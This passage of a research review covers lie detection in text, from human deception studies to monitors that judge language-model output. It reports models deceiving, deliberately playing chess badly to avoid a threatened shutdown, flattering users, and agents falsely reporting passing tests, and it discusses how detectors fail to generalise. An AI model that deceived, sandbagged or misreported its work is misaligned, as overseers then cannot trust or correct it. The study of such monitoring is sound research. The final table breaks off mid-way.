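Loconte and colleagues fitted a regression to see how accuracy depends on the source of the data, the quality of the labels, the text representation, the type of classifier, the test and the balance of lies and truths. The table below gives some of the results. Each figure is the predicted accuracy for one choice, averaged over the mix of all the others. That mix includes datasets with unequal numbers of lies and truths, where high accuracy is easier to reach. This helps explain why most of the figures exceed 74.4%.

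| | Classifiers | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| **Text representation** | | |
| Word categories and text statistics | 620 | 78.0% |
| Term frequencies | 1,048 | 81.1% |
| Embeddings | 1,161 | 79.5% |
| Combinations of these | 804 | 81.9% |
| **Type of classifier** | | |
| Simple statistical models | 1,789 | 79.9% |
| BERT and similar models | 293 | 83.4% |
| Large language models | 511 | 78.7% |
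| **Test** | | |
| Cross-validation | 1,758 | 81.1% |
| Different dataset | 821 | 76.4% |
| **Labels** | | |
| Verifiable | 294 | 82.2% |
| Assigned by the experimenter, not verifiable | 2,673 | 87.9% |
| Inferred from weak indicators | 297 | 12.8% |
| **Source of data** | | |
| Offline experiments | 323 | 62.0% |
| Online experiments | 1,168 | 80.5% |
| Mixed sources | 31 | 96.5% |

In the first two groups, the newer methods have gained little. Embeddings scored 1.5 points above word categories and slightly below plain term frequencies. BERT and similar models did 3.5 points better than simple statistical models, while large language models did 1.2 points worse. Most studies of large language models prompted them without training them on labelled lies, so the comparison partly measures the benefit of training. The review covers reports up to the end of 2025, so it provides little evidence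 about the models of late 2026.

Moving a classifier to a different dataset lowered its score by 4.7 points on average, but some drops were much larger. Loconte and colleagues cite work in which a classifier trained to detect lies about opinions fell to chance on lies about intentions. An operator would therefore have to test a classifier on a new kind of lie to know whether it would lose a few points or fail completely.

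The 12.8% in the table cannot describe real classifiers. If a classifier were right only 12.8% of the time on equal numbers of lies and truths, reversing its verdicts would make it right 87% of the time. Labels inferred from weak indicators, such as people's impressions of who was lying, occur almost entirely in data that researchers gathered from online platforms, so the regression could divide the combined effect of the labels and the platform data in many ways. It happened to assign the platform data a large positive effect and the labels an even larger negative one. The predicted accuracy then applies the negative effect to kinds of data where such labels hardly ever occur. Loconte and colleagues attach a warning to this entry.

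Loconte and colleagues attach no caution to the 96.5% for mixed sources, but it deserves similar caution, since it rests on 31 classifiers from six reports. A more general sign of trouble is that the unexplained variance between datasets rose from 0.29 to 2.73, on the scale the regression uses, when predictors were added. Useful predictors normally reduce unexplained variance. The entries for labels and data source are therefore weak evidence of how either affects accuracy. In particular, the table does not establish that unverifiable labels inflate accuracy by 5.7 points, as Loconte and colleagues suggest they may. The comparisons of text representations and classifiers are safer, because researchers often try several of them on the same statements.

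### Is there a ceiling at 70% to 75%?

Loconte and colleagues argue that verbal lie detection has reached an accuracy ceiling of 70% to 75%. Their main evidence is that very different methods perform similarly. Trained coders who score statements on content criteria reach about 70%, and interviews that make lying mentally harder have reached 71%. Automated classifiers average 74.4%, and switching from word lists to neural networks barely improved their accuracy. If the methods were the limit, better ones should have raised accuracy, so the similar results suggest that the statements themselves may not contain much more information about whether the speaker is lying.

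The agreement between these accuracy figures is less impressive than it seems. Many of the methods judge statements by how detailed they are, and use similar laboratory lies. Researchers who code statements by hand have often tested their rules on the same small samples they used to set them, which inflates accuracy. The interviewing figure is also in doubt, since Verschuere and colleagues cite another meta-analysis that found 60% accuracy, or 55% after correcting for publication bias. Without the inflation, the manual methods might be much less accurate than the classifiers, and the figures would no longer agree.

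The pooled accuracy of 74.4% is an average, not an upper limit. It includes poor classifiers as well as good ones, because Loconte and colleagues counted every version. If accuracy were limited to about 75%, published results would cluster below that value, but they extend far above it.

A theoretical limit does exist for any given kind of statement. With equal numbers of lies and truths, the best possible accuracy is

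½ + ½ × *D*,

where *D* is the largest gap between the true positive rate and the false positive rate that any rule could achieve by reading the text. If liars and truth-tellers wrote exactly the same things equally often, *D* would be 0 and nobody could beat 50%. If they never wrote the same thing, *D* would be 1. A ceiling of 75% means that *D* is 0.5, so no rule, however complex, could catch lies at a rate more than 50 points above its rate of false alarms. Nobody has shown this for any kind of statement, let alone for all of them. Tests of actual classifiers can only show that the limit is at least as high as the accuracy they reach.

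The weakness of single cues does not impose such a limit either, because many cues can be combined. By the calculation in the first section, ten unrelated cues, each with a standardised difference of 0.26, would reach 66% accuracy, about 25 would reach 74%, and 100 would reach 90%. Real cues overlap, since a longer account usually also contains more sensory words and place names, so each new cue adds less than this calculation assumes. The amount of overlap has to be measured, and it may differ between kinds of lies.

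A single score above the supposed ceiling does not refute it. Some high scores are due to luck, since a classifier with a true accuracy of 74% will score anywhere from about 65% to 83% on most test sets of 100 statements. But luck explains very little of the variation in the review, so most high scores must reflect something about the dataset or the study. The lies may be easier to detect, or the classifier may have learned an accidental difference between the lies and the truths, such as the website they came from. A high score on one dataset cannot show which explanation is right, but a high score on independently collected lies of the same kind would be good evidence against a ceiling for that kind.

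The range of 70% to 75% is best read as a summary of what researchers have achieved with their usual data and methods. Loconte and colleagues partly treat it this way. They say that current research conventions are unlikely to raise it, and they propose training one large model on all available collections of lies. A claim of 90% accuracy for a monitor that reads human statements is a reason to question the data. The range is neither a forecast nor a limit for detecting lies by language models, because the data behind it included no such lies.

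### A language model as the judge

Large language models can judge a statement without any training on labelled lies, which makes them convenient as monitors. *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025) reports 12 studies in which Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2024, judged whether people were lying. The model took on various personas to create over 19,000 simulated judges, according to *Can AI tell when someone's lying?* (Higley, 2025), a Michigan State University news article. These judges assessed audio or video recordings, so the results do not directly measure how well the model detects lies in text.

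Its best accuracy was 57.7%, for statements about people's feelings towards their friends, where it had a strong truth bias and classified 72% of the statements as true. When it judged interrogations about cheating, it classified more than three quarters of the interviewees as liars. Higley reports that in one of the studies the model recognised 85.8% of the lies but only 19.5% of the truths. Its balanced accuracy was just under 53%, though it would have seemed excellent if measured only by the lies it caught.

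In most settings, people tend to believe what they are told, but this model was biased towards belief in some settings and disbelief in others. It may have responded more to the interrogation itself than to what the person said. The bias reduced its accuracy most in a set of interviews where human judges are right more than 70% of the time. With a realistic mix of honest and dishonest interviewees, the model got only 15.9% right, far worse than guessing.

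Newer models may well do better, and a different prompt might shift the bias. The studies still give a reason to test any language model judge on honest statements from each setting where it will be used. A judge that seems well calibrated on casual conversation could flag most honest answers as lies in conversations about possible wrongdoing.

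## Deciding which statements count as lies

A classifier trained on texts labelled as lies or truths learns whatever separates the two groups. That may be lying, but it may also be a confounder, something else that goes along with lying in the training data, such as the website the texts came from or the instructions the writers followed. A monitor that has learned a confounder can score well in tests and then fail in use, where lies and the confounder no longer occur together.

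### Fake hotel reviews

In *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination* (2011), Ott, Choi and colleagues wanted to train a classifier to recognise fake hotel reviews. Nobody can be sure which reviews on a travel site are fake, so they paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to write fakes, and used five-star TripAdvisor reviews as the truthful ones. They collected 20 reviews of each kind for each of 20 Chicago hotels, 800 in total. A later extension added 800 negative reviews. According to *Deception detection in text and its relation to the cultural dimension of individualism/collectivism* (2021), the truthful ones came from six travel sites and the fakes again from Mechanical Turk.

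*When lies are mostly truthful* (Loconte and Kleinberg, 2025) reports that the best classifier in the 2011 study reached 89.8% accuracy. Human readers reached about 57% on the positive reviews. But all the truthful reviews came from a travel site, and all the fake ones came from Mechanical Turk. The travel-site reviewers chose to write and most had presumably stayed at the hotel, while the Mechanical Turk workers were paid to write about a hotel they had probably never seen. A classifier that recognised paid writing would therefore do as well on these reviews as one that recognised lying.

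Suppose a classifier identifies the paid workers' reviews by their style alone, without detecting any sign of lying. It flags 90% of those reviews and 10% of the travel-site reviews, so it is 90% accurate on this collection. If a travel site then uses it on its own reviews, where honest and fake reviewers write in the same style, it flags 10% of each, and its balanced accuracy falls to 50%.

Soldner, Kleinberg and Johnson (2022), in *Confounds and overestimations in fake review detection*, name two possible confounders in this research: the source of the reviews and whether the reviewer owned the product. Ownership is harder to notice because people who have never used a product are usually lying if they claim to have used it. A classifier may then learn to detect ignorance of the product, and it will miss owners who lie about what they know. Similarly, a monitor trained on reports from agents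 that never ran a test suite might learn to detect missing details. It could then miss an agent that ran the tests, saw them fail and reported success.

Fake reviews written by Mechanical Turk workers may also be a poor stand-in for the fakes that people actually post. In *Fake Opinion Detection*, Fornaciari, Cagnina and Rosso compared the two and found significant differences. When they trained classifiers on the Mechanical Turk fakes, performance depended much more on how closely the training texts matched the target reviews in topic than on whether those texts were untruthful.

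Developers can easily repeat the hotel-review mistake with language models. If they collect lies by instructing a model to lie and honest statements by asking it ordinary questions, a classifier can learn to recognise the effects of the instruction.

### Labels based on what the writer believes

Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, tried to remove confounders by labelling each text according to its writer's beliefs. They built DEFABEL, three collections of short arguments, two in German and one in English. An argument counts as deceptive if the writer does not believe the claim it defends, whether or not the claim is true. For example, camels store fat in their humps, but someone who believes the humps store water is being deceptive when arguing that they store fat.

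The first German collection used 30 claims on which people disagreed. Participants were told to write a convincing argument for a given claim and were asked only afterwards whether they believed it. People who have just defended a claim may talk themselves into it, because acting against one's beliefs is uncomfortable. A participant who began by lying would then report agreeing with the argument, which would be labeled honest.

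For the second German collection and the English one, the team therefore first established what each participant believed. Participants saw five pairs of opposing claims, picked the claim they believed most strongly, confirmed the choice and explained it. They then wrote two arguments in random order, one for the claim and one for its opposite, and reported their belief again. To give participants some reason to care, the team promised a bonus for convincing arguments and said the texts would appear in a public forum. Each participant contributed one honest and one dishonest text on the same topic, so differences between writers or websites cannot explain differences between the honest and dishonest texts, whereas they can in the hotel reviews.

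None of the roughly 60 cues, including most of those described earlier, was significantly related to lying in any of the three collections. All correlations were between −0.09 and 0.09. A correlation of 0.09 corresponds to a standardised difference of about 0.18, which would give an accuracy of about 54%.

This is weaker evidence against verbal cues than it may seem. Testing 60 cues at once requires a strict standard of significance, and with 804 English texts a correlation had to reach about 0.12 to meet it, which is equivalent to a standardised difference of 0.24. Only three of the reliable cues in the meta-analysis by Hauch and colleagues were stronger than that, so the test could have missed cues of the usual size in DEFABEL. Any such cues might differ from the usual ones in direction, though. In both later collections, the dishonest arguments were slightly longer than the honest ones,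 whereas lies in the meta-analysis were shorter.

Classifiers that combined the cues did no better than chance either. Velutharambath and colleagues tested them on topics that were not in the training data. If the topics had overlapped, and most people in the dataset favoured legal cannabis, a classifier could have scored well by treating every argument against it as a lie. The table compares the results with those for four older English datasets.

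| Dataset | Texts | Best classifier using cues | Fine-tuned BERT-type model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEFABEL, English | 804 | 53% | 53% |
| DEFABEL, second German collection | 968 | 53% | 55% |
| DecOp: opinions on controversial issues | 2,500 | 74% | 78% |
| Opinions on moral issues and friendship | 1,200 | 66% | 62% |
| Plans for the coming week | 1,640 | 63% | 70% |
| Short statements on any topic | 7,168 | 58% | 72% |

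In the first German collection, 57% of the test texts were deceptive, and no classifier got more than 58% right.

The team also asked four language models to judge the texts without training them for the task. When the prompt said that a writer's intention mattered more than factual accuracy, the models still recognised only 4% to 15% of the dishonest English arguments. For example, one participant who was told to argue against their own belief correctly explained that camels store fat, and Mistral-7B judged the text honest because the information was accurate. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made the smaller models call more texts deceptive without making them much more accurate, and larger models did not do notably better. These models all date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones might detect deception that they missed.

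The English test set had only 150 texts, so a score of 53% could reflect a true accuracy of anywhere from about 45% to 61%. The English training set was also smaller, with 654 texts against 2,000 for DecOp. The smaller training set probably does not explain the whole gap, because 800 texts were enough to reach 66% on the opinions about moral issues and friendship.

Velutharambath and colleagues conclude that earlier successes were probably due largely to accidental features of the datasets. Their results are consistent with this but do not establish it, because failure to detect lies in one kind of text cannot explain success in another, and people may really write differently when they argue against their own moral views. The changes in cues between datasets support the conclusion more strongly. For instance, LIWC's "authenticity" score was higher for honest texts in both opinion datasets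 but slightly higher for lies among the short statements on any topic.

### Would accounts of events give more away?

The main objection to generalising from DEFABEL is that arguing is unlike recounting an event. Velutharambath and colleagues raise this objection themselves, saying that a person asked to convince someone uses the same techniques whether or not they believe the claim. Most theories of verbal cues also predict little difference between arguments people believe and arguments they don't. Reality Monitoring compares real memories with imagined events, but an argument about camels draws on neither. Such an argument also contains few personal details that an investigator could check, and repeating an argument one has heard takes little effort.

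Another objection is that the participants may not have been lying. They argued for an assigned side, as students do in a debating club, so their arguments were closer to performed language than to an attempt to mislead. The promise of a public forum weakens this objection, because readers there would not know that the sides were assigned.

The argumentative form cannot be the whole explanation, because classifiers did well on DecOp, which also consists of arguments. But the DecOp participants wrote about their own moral opinions, and nobody told them to be persuasive. They used "I" noticeably more when they were honest, whereas people writing about camels have little reason to mention themselves.

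An agent's statement that it ran the tests describes an event, so DEFABEL provides little evidence about whether such statements contain cues. DEFABEL is more relevant to a model that argues for a conclusion it believes to be false, for example when recommending a product.

Loconte and Kleinberg studied lies about events. They had 1,042 people write two accounts of something that had happened to them in the past two years, such as a car accident or a job interview. One account was true, and in the other they changed the story to gain some advantage, for example by exaggerating the damage from an accident to get more money. Half wrote the true account first. The participants then copied out the parts that were false.

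On average, only 32% of the words in a false account belonged to the marked lies, and the rest was true. Participants said they had taken 46% of the lies from their own past experience and 34% from imagination, so even the lies often had a basis in fact. The best classifier, a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama-3-8B, told true accounts from false ones with 64% accuracy, and the others Loconte and Kleinberg trained reached 55% to 62%. Because the same people described the same events twice, differences between writers cannot explain these scores, but differences in the instructions might. Only the instructions for the false accounts gave participants a goal, and those accounts were about 14 words longer on average, so a classifier could have learned to recognise people making a case for themselves.

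An earlier classifier's accuracy fell from a reported 79% to 56% on these accounts. It still recognised 76% of the true accounts but only 35% of the false ones, down from 78% in its original test. Loconte and Kleinberg argue that it had not simply overfitted to quirks of its original data, because it still performed well on true accounts. They attribute the fall to the true material in the false accounts. But a classifier that called 70% of texts true at random would produce nearly the same pattern, so the result does not show whether overfitting or the true material caused the fall.

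The study also shows a problem with labelling whole texts, since two thirds of a typical account labelled as a lie was true. Texts labelled as truthful can also contain falsehoods. Loconte and Kleinberg cite an experiment in which people wrote about their friends and then marked which parts were false. They marked 37% of the deceptive texts, but also 29% of the supposedly truthful ones. An agent's report may likewise contain ten true statements and one lie about the tests. If the label covers the whole report, the classifier learns to treat the ten true statements as signs of lying. Labelling each claim separately avoids this.

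### What can look like a lie in a language model

In the human studies, researchers asked people what they believed, and the participants had little reason to mislead them. Asking a language model what it believes is less reliable. Smith and colleagues argue that the lack of trustworthy labels is the main obstacle to progress on deception detectors for models, because several things other than lying produce statements that look like lies.

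The simplest reason a model might say something false without lying is ignorance. For example, it may give a wrong answer about a recent event because its training data ended earlier. Researchers often try to rule this out by first asking the question in a neutral setting. If the model answers correctly there and wrongly under pressure, they label the second answer a lie. But if a model guesses at random on a question with four options, it has a 25% chance of being right the first time and a 75% chance of being wrong the second time. This test would therefore find false "lies" on about 19% of the questions the model knows nothing about. Asking each question in several different wordings greatly reduces this risk.

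Role-play is harder to rule out. In the MASK benchmark scenario described earlier, Gemini 2.5 Pro played a secret service agent. Smith and colleagues also asked the model who would be most likely to write prompts like these, and it often named an AI safety researcher or a machine-learning engineer. It rarely gave such answers for prompts collected from real applications. The question itself may have drawn its attention to how artificial the scenarios were, so the model may not have been treating them as fiction before anyone asked.

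Some false answers are attempts to follow awkward instructions. In one test, the model must answer a multiple-choice question about viruses with a single letter, and is told that a correct answer will help the user build a biological weapon. Google's Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so to disrupt the user's plan. A procedure that checks only the letter would record a lie, even though the model told the user what it was doing.

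A model can also make a false statement as a conditioned response to a cue. For example, researchers have trained a model to give wrong answers to any user called Alice. The model may do this without trying to make Alice believe anything, just as an opossum can play dead without a plan. Researchers can test for this by changing what the listener knows. If Alice has already shown that she knows the answer, a model with the goal of misleading her has a reason to change its approach, while a conditioned response should continue unchanged.

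Suppose a model has been trained to give a false answer when a user named Alice asks a question. The answer is a lie if the model believes it to be false. But training may have taught the model that the right answer is different when Alice asks, in which case it believes what it says. Smith and colleagues want to detect strategic deception, meaning attempts to create a false belief in order to achieve something. A monitor built for that purpose should not count conditioned responses like this one, but a monitor built to catch known falsehoods may need to.

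Finally, a prompt can change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and then found it very difficult to make Gemini say otherwise. The effect was weaker when they told it to pretend to be Qwen. In the MASK scenarios, telling it to stop role-playing nearly always made it identify itself as Gemini again. They infer that the first prompt had changed the model's belief about its identity. A researcher who compared the model's answers with and without the first prompt would label "I am Qwen" a lie, although the model may have been sincere.

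Questioning a model usually reveals what it believes, provided its answers agree when the questions are reworded. But this may fail in the cases that matter, because a model maintaining a lie can also lie when questioned. Researchers then have to infer the belief from what the model says in other contexts, and the Qwen example shows why a model's beliefs in one context may not hold in another.

Smith and colleagues consider several ways around these problems. One is to take labels from the model's written reasoning, which is often clear when it states a plan to deceive. But lies that the reasoning doesn't mention are then labelled honest, so a detector could score perfectly by recognising only the plans that the model writes down. Another is to give the model a known belief by training it on many invented documents. This does not always work, and researchers still have to check whether the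 model believes what the documents say.

Agents offer better evidence, because their actions can contradict their words. A false report of a passing test run may be an honest error, but that becomes much less likely if the agent also adds an invented run to the log. But behaviour has more possible causes in realistic tasks than in a simple experiment, and someone has to rule them out case by case.

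### Do language models have beliefs?

These methods assume that a model has beliefs to find. *Still no lie detector for language models* (2024), by the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, argues that training a model to predict the next word, rather than to keep track of what is true, does not rule out its having beliefs. Keeping track of the truth may be a good way to predict text, so whether a particular model does it is an empirical question.

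Whether a statement counts as a lie also depends on what a belief is. On one view, a belief requires an internal structure that represents what the speaker believes, such as a sentence in some language of thought. Smith and colleagues take a more permissive view, associated with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, on which a system has a belief to the extent that attributing it helps predict the system's behaviour. Evidence from inside the model is therefore essential for establishing what it believes on the first view, while consistent behaviour across many situations can be enough on the second.

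The permissive view is still difficult to apply in practice, because predicting behaviour from a belief also requires knowing what the system wants. Biologists can assume that an animal wants food and safety, then work out what it believes from its behaviour. Nobody knows what goals to attribute to a language model, if it has any, so many combinations of belief and goal may fit the same statement.

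A speaker may also have no definite belief. Someone who says they left their keycard at home may have no belief about whether it is on the bed or in a coat pocket. A model that says in one wording that the tests ran, and in another that they didn't, may have no settled belief about the tests. Labeling such cases as either "lie" or "honest" adds errors to the data under any theory of belief.

### Checking one lie detector with another

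To verify that a model is lying, researchers need to know what it believes. If they infer this from the model's own answers, they must already know whether those answers are sincere, which is what a lie detector is supposed to tell them. Using a second tool, such as another language model as judge, does not remove this circularity unless someone has checked that tool by other means.

Labeling errors also distort measured accuracy. Suppose a tool labels 1,000 statements and gets 800 right. A perfect lie detector tested against these labels would score only 80%, because it would disagree with the tool's 200 mistakes. A detector that made the same 200 mistakes would score 100%, so researchers comparing the two would choose the less accurate one.

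Psychologists avoid this circularity by arranging the facts, as in the staged exam theft, so they know who is lying without judging anyone's statement. For an AI agent, the closest equivalent is a record of its commands and their output. The record can show that a failure message appeared in the text the model was working from, although the model may have overlooked it. In simple cases this is strong evidence that doesn't depend on any lie detector. The AI Security Institute's models with verified beliefs, covered in the section on activation probes, are another attempt to avoid the circularity.

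### What a lie label requires

Before labelling a model's statement a lie, researchers should be able to confirm the following:

- The label applies to a specific claim and not to a whole report that also contains true statements.
- There is evidence that the model believed the claim was false when it made it. Evidence that the claim was false is not enough.
- That evidence does not come only from the model's own answers or from another lie detector. Actions and execution records are better sources.
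- The model shows in several wordings that it knows the right answer, so ignorance and lucky guesses are unlikely explanations.
- The prompt did not change the belief itself, as it may have done when Gemini said it was Qwen.
- The model was not openly playing a part or telling the user that its answer was false, or else the researchers have stated in advance how they classify such cases.
- If the monitor is meant to detect strategic deception, the statement changes when the listener's knowledge changes.
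- The honest statements used for comparison come from the same model, on the same topics and under instructions that are as similar as possible.
- Statements that fail these checks get the label "inconclusive", and the researchers report how many there were.

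## Monitors that judge a language model's output text

Psychologists explain verbal cues to lying by the liar's mental effort, missing memories, guilt, and worry that someone will check the story. If a language model has none of these, its lies may lack the cues, or they may contain them anyway because the model learned to write from human text, which includes lies. Theory can't settle this, so researchers have to measure the cues in text that models wrote.

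### Do the causes of human cues apply to models?

Lying seems to take language models more work than telling the truth. In *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models*, Morales, Dominik and colleagues (2026) gave three models 210 multiple-choice questions and told them to answer as a truth-teller, a liar, or someone indifferent to the truth. They counted the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the reasoning each model wrote before answering. Reasoning in the truth-teller role was shorter than in the liar role by 10% for Gemma, 51% for GPT-OSS and 68% for Qwen. Gemma skipped the reasoning altogether in 28% of its truth-teller runs but only 6% of its liar runs.

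The extra reasoning may have little to do with lying itself. Each question had one right answer and three wrong ones, so a model playing a liar had to find the right answer and then choose among the others. It also used some of its reasoning to work out what the role required. Answering without regard for truth took about as many tokens as lying, or more, even though it doesn't require keeping track of the truth.

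Even if lying takes a model more effort, its answer may not show it. A person who invents a story while talking has less attention left for wording, but a reasoning model can finish planning before it starts its answer. In this experiment the answer was a single letter, which is too short to contain a verbal cue.

Missing memories have a rough counterpart in agents. An agent that ran a test suite has the output in its context, while one that never ran it has no output to copy. But models can produce convincing details without a source. In one scenario from *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026), a model speaks for a drug company that has recalled a painkiller because of possible contamination, and a manager wants it to talk about a packaging defect instead. When a customer asked about the recall, the model said a manufacturing inspection had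 found a flaw in the blister-card packaging that could lead to dosage errors. The instructions mention a packaging defect, but no inspection, blister card or dosage error.

Guilt is harder to look for because nobody knows whether a model has anything like it, but researchers can still count the words that guilt and distancing are supposed to produce. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Tells of a Lying Machine* for 5,404 statements by 12 models in 150 Chinese-language games of Werewolf, where some players are secretly wolves and the others try to vote them out. They compared ordinary wolves with ordinary villagers, excluding roles with special powers, and adjusted for statement length and model. Their word lists are loosely based on LIWC, which allows a rough comparison with human liars.

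| Type of word | Human liars, compared with truth-tellers | Models playing wolves, compared with villagers |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | No reliable difference | More |
| Uncertainty | Slightly fewer | More |
| Negations | More | No reliable difference |
| Anger or aggression | More | Fewer |
| References to oneself | No dependable difference | More |
| References to others | More | More |

Only references to others differ in the same direction in both columns. The cues in the game were also weak. Emotional emphasis separated wolves from villagers best, with an AUROC of about 0.57, roughly what an average human word-count cue would give. This difference disappeared without the word *tai* ("too"), which counted as emotional even when a wolf called two matching reports "too much of a coincidence".

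The table compares statements by role, and Cui and colleagues did not check whether any statement was false. A wolf may tell the truth, and a villager may be mistaken. Wolves also know who their teammates are, which gives them different things to talk about. To hold the situation constant, Cui and colleagues had six models write statements for the same 200 moments in the games, once as a villager and once as a wolf with orders to talk like a villager. The wolf versions contained more certainty words and more emotional emphasis. A hidden role may therefore change a model's wording, although the order to imitate a villager could alone have caused the change.

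Liars who worry about being checked should be vague, and *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found roughly this in 1,100 simulated rounds of the game Among Us. The models playing impostors mostly equivocated and seldom stated outright falsehoods, and their language differed only slightly from that of the other players. Models that researchers have trained to give wrong answers behave differently. One wrote that hydrogen has the atomic number 2, which anyone can look up. The vagueness may depend on what the situation rewards, because an impostor loses the game if the others see through it, whereas a model trained to be wrong faces no penalty for being caught.

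So far there is little reason to expect the cues found in human lies to appear in a model's lies, and no reason to expect them to differ from truthful text in the same direction. A developer also cannot simply reuse a classifier trained on human statements. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) found that such a classifier accepted most lies as true once a language model had rewritten them.

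### Where a monitor has the advantage

In other ways, models are easier to study than people. Psychologists usually get one or two statements from each of many strangers. Developers can build a monitor for a single model and collect as many statements from that model as they can pay for. Hopkins and colleagues gathered about 200,000 labelled examples from eight families of models, whereas the English part of DEFABEL has 804 texts.

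Developers can also ask a model the same question repeatedly. Morales and colleagues asked the models each question up to 20 times under each instruction, clearing the model's memory in between. A person who had told a story 20 times would tell it differently.

People differ in how much they say, which limits cues to human lies, and repeated runs of a model help with this problem. In the first section's example, honest accounts contain 30 details on average and lies contain 27.4. With a standard deviation of 10, this cue gives an accuracy of 55%. Suppose a developer has one agent run the same test suite many times, and the number of details in its honest reports has a standard deviation of only 4. If its lies vary equally little, the same gap of 2.6 details is 0.65 standard deviations, and the accuracy is Φ(0.325), or about 63%. These numbers are invented, but in general a difference of a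 given size is easier to notice in a speaker who otherwise varies little.

The advantage applies only to the model and the kind of task the developer sampled, and a new version counts as a different model. The developer also needs examples of the model's lies, and lies it tells when instructed may read differently from those it would tell without instruction.

### Wording, facts and motives

A monitor can detect a lie that sounds normal if it has information showing that the statement is false, or if the conversation contains evidence that the model had a reason to lie.

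The wording of the drug recall reply reveals little, because it reads like an ordinary press statement, and outside knowledge doesn't help, because the company is fictional. But a monitor that can read the instructions can easily judge the reply, because they show that contamination was the concern and that the manager would prefer to talk about packaging. By contrast, a monitor can catch the claim about hydrogen without knowing the motive if it knows some chemistry.

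Each kind of evidence leads to different mistakes. A monitor that checks facts will flag honest errors and can't judge claims it has no way to check. One that looks for motives will flag honest models under pressure and miss lies with no visible motive. One that relies on wording needs cues that may not exist or may vary between kinds of lies. A high test score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which kinds of evidence the test transcripts contained. If a monitor has only an agent's message falsely claiming that "everything passes", it may have none of the three kinds of evidence.

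### Training a classifier on transcripts

One way to build a monitor is to fine-tune a language model on labelled transcripts. Hopkins and colleagues, a team from the AI company Anthropic and its research fellowship, tested this on 12 kinds of situation. Models contradicted facts they had stated correctly before, deliberately played chess badly because the instructions threatened to shut down any strong player, agreed with a user's wrong opinion, or gave a false explanation of how they had reached an answer. The procedure was as follows:

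1. Ask a model a question in a neutral setting and record the answer as its belief.
2. Ask again under pressure, such as a threat or a role to play. If the new answer conflicts with the belief, treat it as a possible lie.
3. Have GPT-5 review the labels with all the background information. This changed about 25% of them.
4. Fine-tune models from Google's Gemma 3 family on about 5,000 transcripts at a time, half of them lies. Each transcript ends with a question such as "Did you lie?", and the model learns to reply with one letter for yes and another for no.
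5. Train on half of the lie types and test on the other half.

The detectors' AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lies in their training data, but stayed between 0.70 and 0.75 on other kinds, barely better than prompting the same model without fine-tuning. Neither longer training nor combining more kinds of lies closed the gap. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples, which suggests that the detectors had found something easy to learn.

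The detectors seem to have learned the surface features of each situation. A detector trained on models that denied being able to do a task with ASCII characters also worked on models that played chess badly on purpose, and both cases involve a model claiming or feigning inability. Detectors trained on factual lies failed on role-play. Hopkins and colleagues found that they could predict transfer better from how similar two situations looked than from their own categories of lies. A detector could score high on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) by detecting agreement, whether or not the model believed what it said.

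The researchers offer three explanations, each of which casts some doubt on the labels. First, a model may not have access to the cause of its own answer. In one situation, the researchers put a star next to the right option in a few example questions, then starred a wrong option in a new one. The model picked the starred option and justified it from the content of the question. If the part of the process that wrote the explanation had no information about the star's influence, the model made up a plausible reason but did not hide the real one. Second, other false answers may be reflexes. Third, a role may change what a model believes, as in the Qwen example in the previous section. If many of the "lies" were not lies, the 12 situations may have had no common feature for a detector to learn.

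The study shows that a score of 0.95 on familiar lies is no evidence that a detector is general, even with plenty of data from the model under test. It does not rule out a general detector. Hopkins and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights, not the whole network, and they did not test lies that models told during real use.

A detector can also learn to recognise instructions to lie. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports a detector with an overall AUROC of 0.94 for one Llama model and 0.98 for a larger one. Over 90% of the deceptive replies came from models instructed to deceive, and on those replies the AUROC was between 0.90 and 1.00. On deceptive replies that no one had asked for, it was between 0.53 and 0.72. This detector used internal activations, but a text classifier could fail in the same way.

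### Asking a second model to judge

The other design uses a second language model as the judge and needs no training. The developer only has to choose the judge, decide what it may see and write a prompt, but each of these choices can change the result.

The framing of the question affects how well a model detects lies. Hopkins and colleagues asked a model "Did you lie?" about its own transcript, and also asked whether the AI in the transcript had lied, as if it were another system. The third-person question worked better for models of every size. Results also depended on the judge's ability. Gemma 3 27B had an AUROC between 0.46 and 0.80, depending on the prompt and the kind of lie. The much larger Qwen3-235B reached 0.98 to 0.99 with simple prompts, well above what the fine-tuned Gemma detectors scored on new kinds of lies.

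Those last figures probably overstate the judge's accuracy. GPT-5 assigned the labels using a list of definitions, and some of the judging prompts contained the same definitions. The list covers omissions, evasions and half-truths as well as false statements, and includes an instruction not to infer intent. A judge can score well by applying the list as GPT-5 did, whether or not this identifies lies. A human annotator agreed with GPT-5 on 80% of factual lies and 70% of false explanations, but checked only ten examples of each. Some of the situations also contain an explicit instruction to lie, which a judge can read if it sees the whole conversation.

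A team from EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, took the judge design further in Aletheia's Quest, a lie-detection competition in July 2026. The models under suspicion had 27 to 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and some had extra training to lie in particular styles. The competition allowed only a small judge, Qwen 3.5 9B. The team's method for the text-only track had four steps:

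1. Hide the suspect's final reply and have the judge answer the user's question from its own knowledge.
2. Show the judge the reply and have it rewrite the reply as a numbered list of factual claims, without persona, emphasis, hedging or filler.
3. Ask the judge whether the reply is honest or deceptive. The prompt tells it to use its own knowledge and to count a reply as deceptive if even one confident claim is false.
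4. Ask again with the two options in the opposite order, to cancel any preference for the first or second option.

The second step removes most of what psychologists would study, including hedging, emphasis and tone, so the judge only checks whether the claims are true.

The table shows the average results on the competition's two validation datasets, Iris and Notus, next to those of a simpler judge that the organisers supplied.

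| | Iris, AUROC | Iris, balanced accuracy | Notus, AUROC | Notus, balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' judge | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
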